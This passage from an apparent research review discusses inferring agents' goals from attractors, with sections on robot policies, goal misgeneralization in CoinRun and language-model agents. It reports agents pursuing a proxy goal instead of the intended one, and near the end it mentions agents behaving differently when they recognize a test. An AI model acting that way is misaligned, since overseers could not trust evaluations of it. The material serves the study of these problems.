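| Pendulum, linear | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Pole on a cart, linear | 5 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid getting up, learned | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
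| Robot hand pushing a cube, learned | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |
| Robot hand lifting a cube, learned | 54 | 50–65% | 65% | 100% |

The first two rows are good evidence, because most starts fail and the method finds most of those that succeed. The figures for the learned policies are much weaker evidence. When Vieira and colleagues compressed the humanoid's state to three numbers instead of two, the method predicted success from every state, and its precision was still 89 percent. So about 89 percent of the test starts succeed, and the 91 percent in the table is hardly better than always predicting success. The last row seems to have the same problem.

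The experiments also required at least two attractors, and Vieira and colleagues restarted every run that found fewer. They then used the known outcomes to merge the graph's nodes (twelve for the humanoid) into success, failure and undecided. They note that the method finds only one attractor if the data contain too few starts near the boundary between success and failure. The analyst with only positive starts found only one for the same reason.

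*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to video of the robot instead of its measured state. The pendulum's graph had several attractors with two compressed variables, but only two attractors with three variables. Aladin and colleagues consider two correct because the pendulum either succeeds or fails. But their training pulls the codes of all failed trajectories together, which encourages a single failure attractor. Vieira and colleagues, whose data the video study reuses, had counted three true attractors for a pendulum with a linear policy.

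Aladin and colleagues also define a region of attraction as all cells with some path to the attractor. In the three-cell example, this would put the middle cell in both regions. *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025) uses the safer definition, in which all of a cell's possible successors must end up in the attractor.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Learning Control Lyapunov Function to Ensure Stability of Dynamical System-based Robot Reaching* (Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, 2014) fits a function V to human demonstrations, such as reaching for a cup. V has its minimum at the end point of the demonstrated paths and, as far as possible, falls along them. A second model, fitted to the same demonstrations, predicts the velocity at each state. The robot follows this model wherever V falls fast enough, and elsewhere it adds the smallest correction that makes V fall. It therefore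 reaches the end point even from places outside the demonstrations.

Here the target is an input, so the correction would bring the robot to wherever someone put the minimum of V, even if that is ten centimetres to the left of the cup. The robot's success is therefore no evidence of what the person was reaching for, but the size of the corrections might be. With the wrong target, the robot would have to override the demonstrated motion near the end of every path, so an analyst could compare possible targets by how much correction each one requires. Khansari-Zadeh and Khatib (2015) learn a potential function that encodes the robot's stiffness as well as its motion, so its shape also has to match how the robot should respond to a push.

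Inverse optimal control starts from a stronger assumption, that the agent minimizes some cost, and tries to recover that cost. Rudolf Kalman posed the problem in 1964 for linear systems, asking which linear policies are optimal for some quadratic cost. Take x' = x + u with the policy u = −kx, which is stable for every k > 1. Solving the optimal control problem for the cost qx² + u² and matching the result to the policy gives

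q = k(k − 2).

For k = 3 the cost is 3x² + u². For k = 1.5, q would have to be −0.75, which would reward the system for being away from 0. The policy with k = 1.5 still brings every trajectory to 0, but it is not optimal for any cost of this form with q ≥ 0. Searching for attractors avoids this difficulty because it does not assume that the agent is optimal.

Even when a cost exists, it is not unique. If we add the rate of change of any smooth function h(x) with h(0) = 0 to the running cost, the total cost from x changes by −h(x) for every policy that brings the state to 0, so the best of these policies stays the same. With h = x², for example, the cost 3x² + u² becomes 5x² + 2xu + u², and u = −3x is optimal for both. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward from demonstrations, has the same problem. In the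 extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

The task is easier if the analyst already has a list of possible goals. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns one policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, including imperfect ones, and checks which policy best explains a new, partly observed trajectory. This works for people or machines with familiar habits, but it can't discover a goal that isn't on the list.

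### When two targets coincide in training

Goal misgeneralization is a good test for any such inference. It occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

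Let p, c and e be the positions of the agent, the coin and the end along the level. Two natural choices of V are the distance to the coin, |p − c|, and the distance to the end, |p − e|. In the training levels c = e, so these are the same function and no amount of data from those levels can separate them. Pushing the agent to a different position doesn't help either, so the analyst has to move the coin. A useful test puts the agent between the coin and the end, because an agent that seeks the coin will then go left and one that seeks the end will go right.

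The procedure would therefore find the true target only if the state variables include the coin's position and the analyst varies it separately from the end of the level. That choice is obvious here because the coin is the point of the game. In a richer environment, many features may always occur together in training, and the agent could be following any of them.

A small separation between two goals during training can be enough to change which one an agent learns. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that training methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result are more robust than random variation.

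Changing the environment can also reveal preferences that trajectories in a single environment do not. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They fitted a score to every object for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of held-out pairs. Shape mattered more than colour, and agents trained on a second goal still valued features of their first.

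These scores provide more information than attractors alone because the experiment tested possible targets against each other. However, they cover only the objects in the experiment, and Brown and Young knew every training goal from the start.

### Potentials for language-model agents

A language model can respond differently each time to the same input, so an agent built on one moves between states at random. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested whether a single number V for each state can explain how often each move occurs. If T(f→g) is the probability of moving from state f to state g, they look for a V such that

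log [T(f→g) / T(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g).

Such a V exists when the agent satisfies detailed balance, which means that in the long run it moves from f to g as often as from g to f. This rules out going round a loop more often in one direction than the other. If the agent can reach every state from every other, detailed balance determines V up to a constant, which removes the ambiguity of the deterministic case. But V is then just minus the logarithm of how often the agent visits the state, so a low V means only that the agent is often there, whatever the reason.

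Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 moves of an agent that proposes formulas to fit a dataset. The two sides of the equation correlated at 0.92. A fitted V always accounts for some of the data, so they built controls in which the states were meaningless strings of integers, and these gave correlations of 0.37 and 0.43. They also wrote V as an explicit function of the formulas' features. Of the moves with a probability above five percent, 70 percent lowered this V and 26 percent raised it, so it is not a Lyapunov function, which no move may raise. States with low V did not always fit the data better, so V did not measure success at the task.

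A simpler experiment shows how an attractor can differ from a goal. Models received a word and had to reply with another whose letters, numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26, add up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied with ATTITUDE when given each of the other words it produced, and it usually failed to give a new valid word when given ATTITUDE. The task didn't favour ATTITUDE over any other correct answer, so the word was an attractor because of the model's tendency to produce it.

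Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, come closest to recovering a target that the experimenters had set. They trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to choose which of eight safety tests to run next and, in a separate task, which of twelve checkpoints in a physics problem to visit next. Each test or checkpoint had a fixed reward that the prompts did not show. After eight rounds of training, they estimated V from the moves alone and compared it with the potential that their theory predicts from the rewards. The correlation was 0.86 for the safety tests and 0.61 for the physics problem. The second figure is weak evidence because a correlation across only twelve states is very uncertain.

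When Song and Zhu added rewards for particular moves, regardless of where they led, training still raised the average reward. But as these rewards came to dominate, the correlation between V and the moves after training fell from 0.78 to 0.46. So an agent can get better at earning reward without learning to move down a clear ordering of states.

Their theory also explains why V could not identify the target in the first task. It predicts that a state's potential is minus the sum of its own reward and the best reward reachable from it in one move. The agent can move to any of the eight states except the one it is in, so the best reward reachable from the highest-reward state is that of the second-highest, and vice versa. The sums are equal, so both states have the same potential and V would not show which has the higher reward. A perfectly trained agent would alternate between them.

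No experiment has yet used the procedure above to recover a planted target. A proper test needs two teams. The first trains agents towards hidden targets, gives some of them two targets, and lets some targets coincide in training. The second may run the agents from any state and change their surroundings, but can't see the rewards or a list of goals. It must name the attractors, map the region each one attracts, and predict what happens from new starts. In the robot studies the researchers knew which outcomes counted as success, and Song and Zhu fixed the states in advance. Until someone runs such a test, nobody knows how often the procedure would find the right target or how often it would give a wrong answer with high confidence.

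### Attractors without goals and goals without attractors

A marble in a bowl has an attractor, a region of attraction and a suitable V (its energy), but nobody would say that it has a goal. Flint accepts such cases as weak optimizing systems and treats optimization as a matter of degree. If the marble is alone, a barrier on the slope creates a new attractor where the marble stops. If a robot is there to get the marble to the bottom, it lifts the marble over the barrier, and the bottom remains the attractor.

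Flint also considers how easily the target can change. Altering a few bits in the robot's memory may send the marble somewhere else just as reliably, but no tiny change to the bowl will do so. An analyst can try both tests on a learned agent. The tests don't show whether the agent has intentions, since a tree can grow back to full size after someone cuts it down at the trunk. But they do distinguish systems that only roll downhill from those that get around obstacles, which matters more for predicting what an agent will do.

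The attractor also depends on both the agent and its environment. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a control signal drew 20 language-model agents towards a set target while an incentive drew them towards a different place. When the control was much stronger, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round. When the incentive was much stronger, they gathered at or near its peak, and when the two were comparable, a group could settle at either. Someone who had observed these agents only under the stronger control, or only under the stronger incentive, would have been wrong about where they settled in the other case.

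Another objection is that what the analyst sees depends on the choice of variables. If we record only a pendulum's angle, the same reading can precede a swing to the left or to the right. In an example with text, from *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed the output of a small model, GPT-4o mini, back to it for 30 steps and grouped the final texts into clusters. Even without any interference, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time.

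When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens of misleading text pushed it permanently out of its original cluster in about 36 percent of runs. When it kept its whole history, the share passed 50 percent at about 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80 percent at 1,500. The text the loop keeps is therefore part of its state, and leaving it out of the analysis would give the wrong region of attraction.

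A partial check for missing variables is to test whether the past helps predict the next step once the current recorded state is known. If it does, the recorded state is incomplete. But the check can't detect a variable that never changed in the data, such as the position of the coin. For an agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, whether it is being tested is also such a variable.

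Finally, some agents finish a task and move on. A delivery robot's position has no attractor, because the robot leaves every address it reaches. If the state also includes the outstanding deliveries, V can be the number remaining, and the attractor is the set of states with none left. If new orders keep arriving, the analyst can study one delivery at a time. For a robot that patrols the same route forever, the attractor is the route. Flint's example of a person who works to make money is harder, because there is no maximum bank balance at which the process would stop.

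For such cases Flint suggests a time limit, so that a system counts as optimizing if it moves towards the target set until some time T. The answer may then depend on T. When Vieira and colleagues limited the humanoid's speed, some trajectories counted as failures only because the robot had not yet stabilized when the recording ended. A system may also have no attractor. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that the same model, fed its own output, can converge, cycle or drift without limit, depending on the prompt. For a loop that drifts, the procedure should return no target.
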